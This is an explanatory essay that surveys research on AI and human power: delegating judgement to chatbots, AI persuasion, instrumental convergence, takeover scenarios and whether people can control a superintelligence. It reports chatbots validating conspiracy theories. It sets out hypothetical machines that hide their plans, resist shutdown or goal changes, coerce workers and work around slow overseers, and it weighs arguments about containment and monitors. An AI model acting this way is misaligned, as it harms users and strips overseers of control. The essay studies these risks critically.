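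The argument goes back to *The Extended Mind* (1998), which Clark wrote with David Chalmers. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to go to a museum, he looks up the address, much as someone else would recall it from memory. Clark and Chalmers conclude that the notebook is part of Otto's mind. If so, testing Otto without his notebook makes no more sense than testing someone else without part of their brain, and the same may be true of testing a programmer without her AI.

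Clark also points out that AI can improve human thinking. After programs surpassed the best human players of the board game Go, human players began to make better and more original moves. They could study how the programs played but still had to choose every move themselves in a match.

Otto's notebook meets demanding conditions: he always has it with him, he can easily find what he needs in it, and he trusts it automatically because he wrote down only things he had already accepted. A chatbot meets the last condition least well, because it produces claims its user has never checked. Clark recognises this danger and wants people to learn what to trust and when.

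The reply fails if people cannot count on having the tool. The company that provides it can raise the price, change how the tool behaves or withdraw it. How much this matters depends on what is at stake and whether there is a substitute. A driver whose satnav fails can ask for directions, but a patient may be seriously harmed if the AI fails during a colonoscopy and the doctor has stopped looking carefully.

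It also fails if people need the lost skill to use the tool safely. A doctor has to decide whether a spot the AI has marked is really a growth, and a programmer has to notice when AI-written code is wrong. If they lose that ability, they may not realise it. METR's first group of developers could not tell whether AI was making them faster or slower.

Finally, some skills are part of running one's own life. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) argues that losing a skill is not necessarily disempowering. Someone who has GPS loses nothing important by forgetting how to navigate by the stars. The loss is disempowering if people needed the skill to see the world accurately, work out what they value or act on those values. A tool that took over these tasks could make people less able to decide what was worth doing, even if it helped them get almost anything done.

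### Whose judgement is it?

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could disempower its user:

- **Reality distortion.** The user may come to believe something false, as when the chatbot agrees that strangers are spying on them.
- **Value judgement distortion.** The user leaves moral judgements to the chatbot, for example by asking whether their partner is a bad person and accepting its verdict.
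- **Action distortion.** The user hands over actions that should express their own values, such as what to write to someone they love.

Only about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, but at 100 million conversations a day, that would mean about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

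These figures describe what could happen to users, because researchers can seldom tell from a conversation whether someone acted against their own values. Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual reality distortion in about one conversation in 2,100, and of actual action distortion in about one in 5,600. Some users sent romantic or family messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others ended relationships or lost money because of conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed, and most still believed the theories. The true rates could be higher, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

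The study has clear limits. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and Claude rated the conversations, although human raters mostly gave similar ratings. The study also didn't compare AI advice with the advice people get elsewhere, so it shows that people delegate personal judgements to AI, but not that they delegate more of them than they otherwise would. Someone who shows a friend every text before sending it is handing over the same kind of decision, and friends can be wrong about a partner too.

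Perhaps the most worrying result comes from a separate set of conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Users may like to hear that they are right, or they may want somebody else to decide. Either way, training an AI to earn good ratings could make the problem worse. Conversations with this potential for disempowerment also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though Sharma and colleagues do not know why.

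In most of these cases the user asked for the chatbot's opinion, but AI can also change people's minds when someone else uses it to persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in text conversations about British political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, were paid to prepare and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, they moved opinion by 8.3 points and AI moved it by about 14.

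AI had an advantage mainly because it could provide more information. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. In another experiment, AI and professional fundraisers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

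A person who changes their mind after hearing good arguments keeps control of their judgement and may be better informed. But more information gives people more control over their judgements only if they can tell which of it is true, and the participants were poor at this. Inaccurate claims persuaded them about as well as accurate ones, and those who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied.

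The effects had also faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were also paid to take part, whereas a voter can close the chat window. A single conversation is therefore unlikely to change someone's politics for long. The effect on people who talk to the same chatbot every day is less clear.

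Cheap AI persuasion could help a small charity compete with a large one, or it could give more influence to those who can already afford the best AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign could use the same systems, the companies that build them could still affect the outcome by deciding which positions the systems can be used to argue for.

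## Would more intelligent machines gain power, and would people lose it?

More intelligent machines could probably gain more power, but intelligence alone would not guarantee it. People would not automatically lose whatever power the machines gained. People would lose the most power if some machines had goals that no amount of resources could satisfy and were strong enough to take the resources they could use.

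The fear of machines taking power is mainly about AI agents that pursue goals of their own, rather than AI tools that serve somebody's purposes. An agent has a goal in this sense if it chooses actions because they promote some outcome, whether or not it is conscious. Bales points out that writers on AI takeover have mostly argued that such agents would gain power, and have paid much less attention to whether people would then lose it.

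### Why would a machine seek power?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six abilities that could make a machine powerful: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, persuading people, hacking, inventing technology and earning money. A machine with one of these abilities could use it to get the benefits of other abilities it lacks. If it were good only at hacking, for instance, it could steal money, rent more computers and pay people to do physical work. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the machine hides its plans until it is strong enough to carry them out openly.

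*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that a machine with these abilities would have reason to use them for itself, whatever its goal. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligent machine might care only about counting grains of sand. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because these help with nearly everything. The sand-counting machine would have reason to avoid being switched off and to stop people from changing its goal, because either would lead it to count less sand. It would also have reason to acquire money, energy and computers, which would help it count. A more intelligent machine would be more likely to work this out.

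Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as an agent that might give itself the new goal of keeping its promises so that others would make deals with it. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* goes further and denies that rational agents must try to keep their goals at all. A woman who stops wanting to be a pianist and sells her piano, for instance, isn't neglecting her goal, because she no longer has it. This seems right once the goal has changed, but it doesn't address the time before the change. If a machine can predict that engineers will replace its goal tomorrow, stopping them today still serves its current goal.

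### How far does instrumental convergence hold?

Several researchers have tried to prove that most goals would lead a machine to seek power. The best-known attempt, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, uses a simple mathematical model in which keeping options open is the better strategy for most goals. Suppose a machine can shut down, which leads to one final state, or keep running, which lets it choose among four others. If its goal ranks the five states in random order, shutdown comes first 20% of the time. In the other 80% of cases, even though nobody gave the machine a desire to survive, it has reason to keep running.

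Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that this result depends on how the model represents shutdown. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the machine can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has a thousand states, the same reasoning implies that the machine will nearly always choose to go there. Answering that an intelligent machine would see these states as much the same does not save the argument about shutdown, because the number of states would then be a poor guide to what the machine will do.

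In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives an imaginary agent random desires and works out which choices standard decision theory would favour. With two options, the agent is equally likely to choose either. With three or more, it tends to choose the ones that leave less to chance. Suppose one option leads to a certain outcome and two others each lead to a lottery over a hundred outcomes. The lotteries mix good outcomes with bad, so their expected value is nearly always middling, whereas the certain outcome is as likely to be very good as very bad. The agent will therefore choose the certain outcome almost half the time, rather than a third.

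Gallow found two more tendencies, one towards keeping one's desires and one towards choices that leave more choices for later. He found none towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as self-improvement and acquiring resources. The tendencies can conflict, because having more choices later makes the future less predictable, and Gallow says he has no idea which would be stronger in a particular decision. He concludes that these findings only weakly support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

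But he makes the doubtful assumption that we can't infer how much the agent likes one outcome from how much it likes any other. With real goals, these preferences are rarely unrelated. A machine that valued steel would presumably value almost every future with plenty of steel in it, so iron ore would be useful to it in many situations.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds more truth in instrumental convergence. He defines an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. He proves that if one option makes possible everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If that option widens the range in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept some risk to get it.

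Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so often neither option gives more power in this sense. Tarsney shows that an agent's preference then depends on its goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. With one kind of power, the agent can rule out any one of them and leave the other nine equally likely. With the other kind, it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest, which gives that outcome a 25% chance. An agent that likes every outcome but one prefers the first kind, which makes a good outcome certain instead of 92% likely. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives that outcome a 25% chance instead of 11%. Predicting which kind of power a machine would seek therefore requires knowing something about its goals.

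This uncertainty matters much less for an agent that could get nearly absolute power, because an agent that could bring about almost any outcome could achieve almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is therefore a better guide to how a machine would behave if it could realistically overpower everyone else than if it were one of many rivals.

A machine might still want power without wanting it at any price. Thorstad separates three claims:

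- Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- Many intelligent agents would pursue power.
- Many would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would lose its power permanently and catastrophically.

Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power but do not usually destroy every rival.

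Thorstad thinks AI systems would probably have scruples too, because developers don't pick the systems' goals at random. He told GPT-4o, a language model well behind the best available, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understands what people would object to, but weaker evidence about how an agent would act over months of work towards a goal, since an agent can know that something is wrong and do it anyway.

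Neither Gallow nor Thorstad claims to have shown that machines would not seek power. Tarsney says that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. The arguments for instrumental convergence are good reason to take this possibility seriously, but we can't tell from them how likely it is, because that depends on how training shapes a machine's goals.

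### What does power require besides intelligence?

A machine might be highly intelligent and want power without being able to get it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this point central to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think the word "intelligence" blurs the difference between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. They expect AI capabilities to grow indefinitely. But a capable system gains power only if it gets access to money, machinery, accounts or people, and they think society can limit that access.

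Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI with people who use AI, rather than with people on their own. If a company's lawyers can use the same model as an AI agent, the agent's advantage over them may be small. They think speed gives machines a decisive advantage at chess but matters little in most real work. They expect people are already close to the best possible performance in some fields, because outcomes there depend so much on chance. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

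They expect the spread of AI to be slow where mistakes are costly. The medical software company Epic built a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One sign it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was little help to doctors who had not yet noticed the infection. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners first had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work.

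Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that greater intelligence reliably beats other advantages. Elephants are much more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them. She also warns against concluding that a machine could outdo humanity because it outdoes one person. The Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people for several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant scientists of the century, working on it, and someone twice as clever as him could not have built the bomb alone.

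This is a strong objection to the idea that a single, slightly superhuman machine would quickly take over. It is weaker if a developer runs a million copies of the machine, because together they would be more like a society than a person. Grace accepts that the outcome depends on how much thinking the machines do in total, and on how much of it goes towards seizing power. She also notes that AI systems lack some of the things that make people powerful. They cannot own property or vote, and their owners keep what the systems earn.

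Seizing power also takes effort and can fail. Grace says that controlling the universe might help her find romance, but that trying to take it over would be an absurd way to look for it. Suppose a machine can achieve 60% of its goal by ordinary means and 90% if it seizes power, but nothing if it tries and fails. If p is the chance of failure, trying is worthwhile only if 0.9 × (1 − p) is greater than 0.6, so p must be below one in three. If ordinary means would achieve 89% of the goal, p must be below about 1%. A machine that can achieve most of its goal by ordinary means therefore has much less reason to try seizing power, unless it is almost sure to succeed.

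Even people with very high hopes for AI expect limits. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei predicted that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. He also listed what would hold it back:

- **The speed of the physical world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, however quickly a machine thinks.
- **Missing data.** More intelligence may not help much where nobody has made the necessary measurements, as in parts of particle physics.
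- **Complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that even a far better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- **People.** Laws, clinical trials and old habits all slow things down.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing can travel faster than light, for instance.

Amodei expected intelligent machines to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by designing better experiments, but not around the laws of physics.

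### Which of these limits still hold?

Results from 2026 weaken the idea that people are already near the limit of how persuasive anyone can be. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was more persuasive than elite debaters and professional fundraisers, largely because it could provide more information in the same time. So speed mattered in one of the fields where Narayanan and Kapoor had expected it not to.

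The experiments do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's actual prediction, which was about persuading people to act against their own interests. Participants lost nothing by changing an opinion, and those who gave to charity gave up only part of a £1 bonus. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed tests with small donations because so little is at stake. The experiments also do not show that a machine would gain power by persuading people, since the researchers chose the topics and anyone with access to the same systems could have done the same.

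Companies can partly remove the limits that people impose on AI. The human work that follows coding has limited how much finished software people get from AI tools, but the company that He and colleagues studied let AI do more of the reviewing. A firm that finds human checks too slow can reduce them. Hospitals and aircraft makers have less freedom to do so because regulators can stop them.

The physical limits remain. A trial that has to follow patients for five years can't finish sooner, and a new power station needs concrete and steel as well as a design. These limits would slow a machine that needed new medicines or factories, but would do less to slow one that could get what it wanted through software, money and persuasion.

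Most of these limits affect how quickly machines could gain power, rather than how much they could eventually have. Grace herself says that AI systems might take power in the long run if nothing else changed. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, though an army is one of the most direct ways to gain power over people.

### Would a gain for machines be a loss for people?

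Machines could gain a great deal of power without people losing any, given Bales's distinction between power-to and power-over. Instrumental convergence gives machines a reason to seek power-to, which one party can gain without another losing it.

Tarsney gives an example in which power-to is harmless. Some friends are ordering a pizza, and each would go along with any topping that someone else suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza, and they can all have it because nobody insists on anything. If they want different toppings and refuse to give way, one person can be sure of getting mushrooms only if the others can't prevent it. Whether people would lose power therefore depends on how far machines' goals conflict with theirs.

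Bales assumes for the sake of argument that the machines do not care about human wellbeing, and gives two reasons why people might still lose power. Machines could harm people while gaining or using power-to, or they could seek power over people because it would be useful.

Competition for resources is the simplest case. Suppose a region's power stations produce 100 units of electricity a day, of which households use 60. An AI system that runs a computing business buys 30 units, which leaves enough for everyone. The business then grows until the system can outbid the households for 70 units, leaving them with half of what they used before. People can no longer heat their homes properly, even though the system has stolen nothing and given nobody an order. If it had built its own solar panels in an empty desert, the households would have lost nothing. The harm comes from large demand for a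 scarce resource, and human companies can cause it too.

Machines could also use the power they gained to harm people without taking anything from them. Suppose the system now owns a valley that nobody else wanted and dams the river to produce more electricity. Farmers downstream lose the floods that watered their fields. Bales quotes the sociologist Heinrich Popitz's observation that anyone who changes the physical world also changes the conditions in which others live. People do this to one another all the time, and the farmers' prospects would depend on whether a court could still make the system open the dam.

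### When would a machine want to control people?

A machine could use power over people to make them work for it and to stop them from shutting it down or building a rival. Bales points out that both reasons for controlling people apply only within a certain range of ability, which he calls the Goldilocks zone. A machine below this range is too weak to control people. A machine above it doesn't need to, because it can do the work better itself and people pose little threat to it.

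Imagine an AI system that runs a group of mines and depends on a thousand technicians to repair its robots. At first the technicians can switch it off. Later it controls their pay, their housing and the security cameras, which gives it the means to keep them obedient. It also has a motive, because it still needs their repairs and they could still sabotage it. Later still, the robots repair each other and nobody can get near the controls, so the system ignores the technicians.

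The town's residents might not be much better off. The system no longer tries to control them, but it also no longer has any reason to keep their water clean. The zone therefore limits only the danger that machines will seek to control people. A machine can still deprive people of resources, whether or not it depends on them or they threaten it.

It is also unclear whether the zone exists. If abilities grow gradually, machines should pass through it at some point. A machine might also be in the zone if its abilities were uneven, for example if it was very good at strategy but still needed people for physical work. But any machine able to control people on a large scale might already be too capable to need them.

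### Would it use force or trade?

Even a machine that needed people might do better to pay them than to coerce them. Countries often trade for what they want instead of fighting for it, because war is destructive and they might lose. People under attack would fight back, probably with the help of AI systems they still controlled, and they might find allies among other machines. Trade can also discourage an attack, since the attacker would lose a trading partner.

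Suppose a machine uses people's work to produce 100 units of something it values. If it pays them 30, it keeps 70. If it forces them to work, it keeps 90 after paying for guards, but there is a one in four chance that they rebel and shut it down, leaving it with nothing. Force then yields 67.5 units on average, so the machine should trade. If it becomes strong enough to cut the chance of a successful rebellion to one in twenty, force yields 85.5 on average, which is more than it gets from trade. The argument that machines would choose to trade with people therefore works best while people can still resist.

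Trade protects people less if they have nothing to sell, too, and a machine that could do all its own work would have no reason to pay them. Bales also cites research finding that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but that trade with many others can make it more likely because each country then depends less on any one partner. A machine with many other machines to trade with might similarly have less to lose from a conflict with people. Finally, a machine could use trade itself to gain power over people, as a lender can over a borrower who has no other source of credit.

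### How much would a machine want?

Most of the worst outcomes depend on machines having what Bales, following Richard Ngo and colleagues, calls broadly scoped goals, which extend far into the future and over a large scale. A machine with such a goal always has reason to achieve more of it. A machine with a narrow goal needs few resources and has little reason to take control of a country.

Some goals are broader than they sound. Suppose a city wants an AI system to manage its reservoir. If the goal is to keep the reservoir at least 60% full this month, the system will adjust some valves and have nothing more to do. But it can never finish if the goal is to make it as likely as possible that the city never runs out of water. It could build a second reservoir, buy up farmers' water rights, help elect a friendlier mayor and make sure that nobody ever replaced it. Each step might reduce the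 risk only slightly, but a system with no other goal would have no reason to stop.

Yudkowsky's best-known remark on AI is that a machine need not hate people to destroy them, because they are made of atoms it could use for something else. Bales calls this chilling, but adds that nobody has established that machines would have goals broad enough to lead to this. Grace notes that people rarely plan a hundred years ahead and tend to prefer employees who stick to their roles, so developers may also have little reason to build machines with such goals.

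Machines with broad goals might leave people comfortable. In another of Bales's cases, people keep most of the Earth's resources while machines use the rest of the galaxy to build their own civilisation. The machines might do this because they care about people a little, or because people have weapons that would make the Earth not worth fighting for. People could still live good lives, but almost everything that happened from then on would be outside their control. Bales leaves open whether this should count as disempowerment.

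Bales concludes that machines could disempower people in several ways, but that the most radical forms would require machines to become extremely powerful. He accepts that the case for human disempowerment would be fairly strong if some machines were far more capable than people, had broad goals that people failed to make safe, and sought power without limit. Yudkowsky and Bostrom take these assumptions seriously, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre goes further, claiming that a superintelligence would absorb power even from the people who built it. Bales finds the existing arguments for the three assumptions speculative. He is sceptical of an AI takeover but considers the question unsettled.

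Milder losses would require much less. Many machines with modest goals could together use up what people need, much as locusts can strip a field though each eats little. Bales sets these cases aside because they would need a separate study of how large numbers of systems interact. People could also lose power without any machine seeking it, if they let machines make decisions because machines were faster or cheaper.

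## Can a less intelligent party control a superintelligence in principle?

Nobody has proved whether people could control a superintelligence. Mathematicians have found limits on control, but these rule out less than the titles of some papers suggest. The more worrying arguments are informal and concern how people would fare against a machine that thinks much faster than they do and has options they haven't imagined.

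Less intelligent people often control more intelligent ones. A landlord can evict a brilliant tenant, and a jury can send a clever fraudster to prison. But the landlord and the jury rely on the police and the courts, and no tenant or fraudster is more capable than all those people put together, while a superintelligence might be. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that chimpanzees should have been careful about building humans if they had had the choice. He adds that people will have an advantage, because they can control much of how they build intelligent machines and give them power.

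### Could a program check whether an AI is safe?

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known proof. It assumes a best case in which people have stated a reliable way of preventing harm in a precise programming language. A superintelligent machine runs a program R on the state of the world, D, and acts on the result. The machine is "containable" if some control strategy stops it whenever R would harm people and lets it run otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and correctly determines, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people.

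The proof uses Alan Turing's 1936 result on the halting problem. Some programs finish and others run forever, and Turing showed that no procedure can correctly predict which will happen in every case. If one could, a programmer could write a program that ran the procedure on its own code and then did the opposite of what was predicted, making the prediction wrong.

Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm checker would solve this impossible problem:

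1. Suppose that the procedure Harm exists.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and, if T finishes, carries out an instruction that harms people.
3. T can't hurt anyone, because it runs in isolation from the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T finishes, and only then.
4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. "Yes" means that T finishes, and "no" means that it runs for ever.
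5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every program. Since that is impossible, Harm cannot exist.

To apply this to superintelligence, they assume that the machine could run any program on any input and could take at least one harmful action.

Even a short program's behavior can be hard to predict. For example, a computer that controls a dam could be programmed to search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and to open the floodgates if it finds one. Mathematicians have wondered since 1742 whether such a number exists, and working out whether the program would ever open the floodgates would settle the question.

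The dam's operators don't need to answer that question, though, because they can refuse to run the program. The theorem rules out a perfect filter, which stops every harmful program and allows every harmless one, but not a cautious filter that allows only programs somebody has proved safe. A cautious filter would reject some harmless programs, and in the extreme case it could reject everything. The theorem does not settle the important question of whether such a filter would ever accept a machine as capable as a superintelligence.

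The theorem also allows proofs about particular programs. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before they stop. When they wrote, the record holder among programs with five internal states stopped after 47,176,870 steps. Nobody knew whether another program could beat it, because about 40 others seemed to run for ever but no one had proved that they did. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining cases and proved that none beat the record, although no general method exists for settling such cases for programs of every size.

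Engineers use formal verification to prove that a particular program has a particular property. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that this works for restricted tasks such as train scheduling. They think it could not work for a superintelligence, which would be written in a general-purpose programming language and take the state of the world as its input.

The point about language is weak. In 2009 researchers in Australia proved that seL4, an operating system kernel written in the general-purpose language C, always does what its specification requires. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took roughly 20 person-years. The point about input is more serious. Engineers can specify what an operating system should do in response to each request, but nobody can yet specify which possible changes to the world would count as harm. Alfonseca and colleagues assumed at the start that this problem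 was solved, so the hardest part of proving an AI safe may have little to do with the halting problem.

The proof also does not depend on how intelligent the machine is. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and rubber, under strict discipline, is in effect a universal machine. It follows that no procedure could decide, for every set of written instructions, whether a clerk who followed them would do harm. Employers can supervise clerks nonetheless, so if superintelligence is harder to control than a clerk, the reason must be what it can do.

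### Does a controller need a response to everything?

Cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and living things, offers an argument that does depend on what the machine can do. The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety holds that a controller needs enough different responses to match the different disturbances it faces. In its simplest form, with D possible disturbances and R possible responses:

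**Number of different outcomes ≥ D ÷ R**

Suppose an AI system runs a port and can go wrong in 12 ways. Its overseer can respond by slowing the cranes, diverting the ships or calling in a human crew. Suppose also that a given response leads to a different outcome for each fault. With 12 faults and three responses, she must use at least one response for four or more faults, so at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 different outcomes remain possible however well she chooses. If only one outcome is acceptable, each response can produce it for at most one fault, so she succeeds in at most three cases out of 12. She would need at least 12 responses to succeed every time.

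The same limit applies to information. *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (Ashby, 1958) relates Ashby's law to Claude Shannon's theorem on how much noise a correction channel can remove from a message. In the port example, the faults carry log₂ 12 (about 3.58) bits and the responses carry log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits. The difference of 2 bits corresponds to the four outcomes.

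A superintelligence could presumably do far more than 12 unwelcome things, including many that no overseer had thought of. Its overseers would also struggle to predict the effects of their own responses. Chin and colleagues cite a related theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby, which they interpret as saying that a decision-maker needs a good model of whatever it manages. People would probably have a poor model of a mind much more complex than their own.

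But the result for the port assumes that any given response leads to a different outcome for each fault. An off switch breaks this assumption because it stops the port whatever has gone wrong, and one response can be enough if it works against every fault. Some differences between outcomes may also not matter to the overseer. If all four are acceptable to her, three responses may be enough. The law also leaves out how likely each fault is. She is better off if the likely faults are the ones she can handle, but a hostile machine would choose a fault that she couldn't.

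The overseer could also reduce the 12 faults to three by taking away the machine's access to the fuel valves, the payroll and the port's outside network. Chin and colleagues distinguish a system's intrinsic variety, which is what it can do, from its effective variety, which is what it will do. A heating system that could warm a house in a blizzard has less effective variety if its owner has set it never to run at full power. Similarly, an overseer might need only a few responses to control an extremely capable machine with few permissions.

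Or she could use other machines to add responses. Ashby ended his 1956 textbook with a chapter on amplifying regulation, in which a person with limited abilities builds a regulator that can cope with more than the person could. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that people can control AI effectively without approving every action, because limited permissions, automated monitoring and tested emergency procedures can take over much of the work. These arrangements must still be able to constrain the system when conditions change. An organisation may have the authority to shut a system down, for example, but no acceptable way to keep essential services running without it.

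Both methods have drawbacks. If people restrict a superintelligence to what they can manage themselves, they lose most of the benefit of having one. If they add machines to watch it, they must be able to rely on those machines, but a simple monitor may miss a new kind of fault, and one as capable as the superintelligence may itself be hard to control.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) nevertheless argues that the main danger is how much critical infrastructure a machine controls, rather than how intelligent it is. A machine that manipulated people into helping it would still have to get past institutional and technical barriers. The paper also expects a machine's abilities in the physical world to grow over months or years, because experiments take time. But it acknowledges that barriers offer no protection if a machine gets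 past them before anyone responds and can do damage immediately. This could happen quickly in digital systems.

Under the law of requisite variety, people controlling a system need either responses that work against many different actions or a way to limit the actions available to it. The law does not show that they must be as intelligent as the system. A bank vault, for example, can hold a very clever burglar. A superintelligence would be hard to control if it could defeat both the responses and the limits.

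### Could people keep meaningful control?

Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, argues that it probably would defeat them. His paper *Control Inversion* (2025) defines meaningful human control by five properties. The examples here imagine an AI that runs a country's electricity grid:

- **Comprehensibility.** The operators can understand why it cut off a district.
- **Goal modification.** They can tell it to put hospitals ahead of low prices.
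- **Behavioural boundaries.** They can forbid it to overload a power line, whatever the benefit.
- **Decision override.** They can reverse a particular decision and reconnect the district.
- **Emergency shutdown.** They can turn the whole system off.

Aguirre gives three reasons to think that people could not keep this kind of control over a superintelligence.

Aguirre first argues that control is inherently adversarial, so people would be trying to constrain something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are, and would eventually lose the constraints they started with. This assumes that the machine would have a goal its controllers were trying to block. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter among the more optimistic researchers. They agree that people might find it nearly impossible to control a much more intelligent system that was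 trying to escape. But they point out that the designers decide its goals, and that greater intelligence is no threat in a system whose only goal is to help people achieve theirs. Aguirre's argument therefore applies most clearly to a machine whose designers have failed to give it the right goals.

His argument about speed would apply even to a perfectly aligned machine. He imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the rate of the rest of her company. While she sleeps for eight hours, her staff live through 400, or ten 40-hour working weeks. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reviewing the paper in *Import AI 435* (2025), describes loyal staff who can't wait weeks for each answer and so find well-meaning ways to work around her, until the company increasingly runs without her even though she is still chief executive.

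People can already control some systems that are faster than they are by setting limits in advance. For most of the trading day, American stock exchanges automatically halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7%. People had time to deliberate over that rule, and a computer enforces it faster than any trader could react. The slow executive could have the bank block any payment above a certain size until she approved it. This works only for dangers she has foreseen, and each block is a long delay for a company that runs 50 times faster than she does. Pressure to remove the blocks will grow as she reserves more decisions for herself.

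Aguirre thinks differences in complexity and depth of thought could also make control meaningless. Operators might have a working override but not know when to use it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) raises the same problem for Philip Pettit's idea that people are free if they can contest the power over them. To contest an interference, people must be able to tell that it is arbitrary, which may require a level of understanding similar to that of the power interfering with them.

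However, it is often easier to check an answer than to find it. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287. He reportedly said that finding these factors had taken him "three years of Sundays", but anyone who can do long multiplication can check them in an hour. People could control a superintelligence's mathematics this way without understanding how it found the answers. This would not work for its claim that a new tax would make the country happier in 30 years, because no quick calculation would settle it. Researchers have begun to measure how far a weaker overseer can check a stronger system's work in practice.

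Finally, Aguirre argues that competition pushes companies and countries to develop AI quickly and delegate more to it, and that a system that can copy itself may spread beyond its developer's reach. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) explains how control can fail even if the technology for it works. Technical control means that people are able to monitor, constrain or stop a system. Institutional control means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. An engineer who can turn off the grid AI but would lose her job for doing so has only technical control, as does a regulator who learns of a problem after the damage is irreversible.

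These are good reasons to expect people to fail to control a superintelligence, but they do not show that control is impossible in principle. Aguirre himself points out that governments have made enormous efforts to control their most powerful weapons. They could at least try to do the same with AI.

### Does AI absorb power?

Aguirre concludes that as AI becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, it will increasingly absorb power instead of granting it to its users the way a tool does. In its newsletter *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025), the Future of Life Institute presents this as correcting the belief that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain unprecedented wealth and power. On Aguirre's account, whoever built it first would control it only briefly, if at all.

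This conclusion depends on his claim that control will fail. If people kept all five kinds of control over the grid AI, it would add to their power, however intelligent it was. If they lost control, they would not necessarily lose as much power as the machine gained, since one party can become more capable without making another less so. But whoever built it could no longer rely on being able to use its abilities, and that alone undermines the main reason for racing.

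Clark finds such arguments increasingly hard to rebut, because problems that Aguirre and others predicted years ago have begun to appear in real AI systems. This is some reason to trust their judgement about what will go wrong if companies continue as they are. But it can't show that every method would fail, and Aguirre doesn't claim it does. He says people might be able to control a superintelligence if they built it from formally verified systems, took extreme care and expanded its abilities gradually, but that this would require an almost complete reversal of current priorities and practices.

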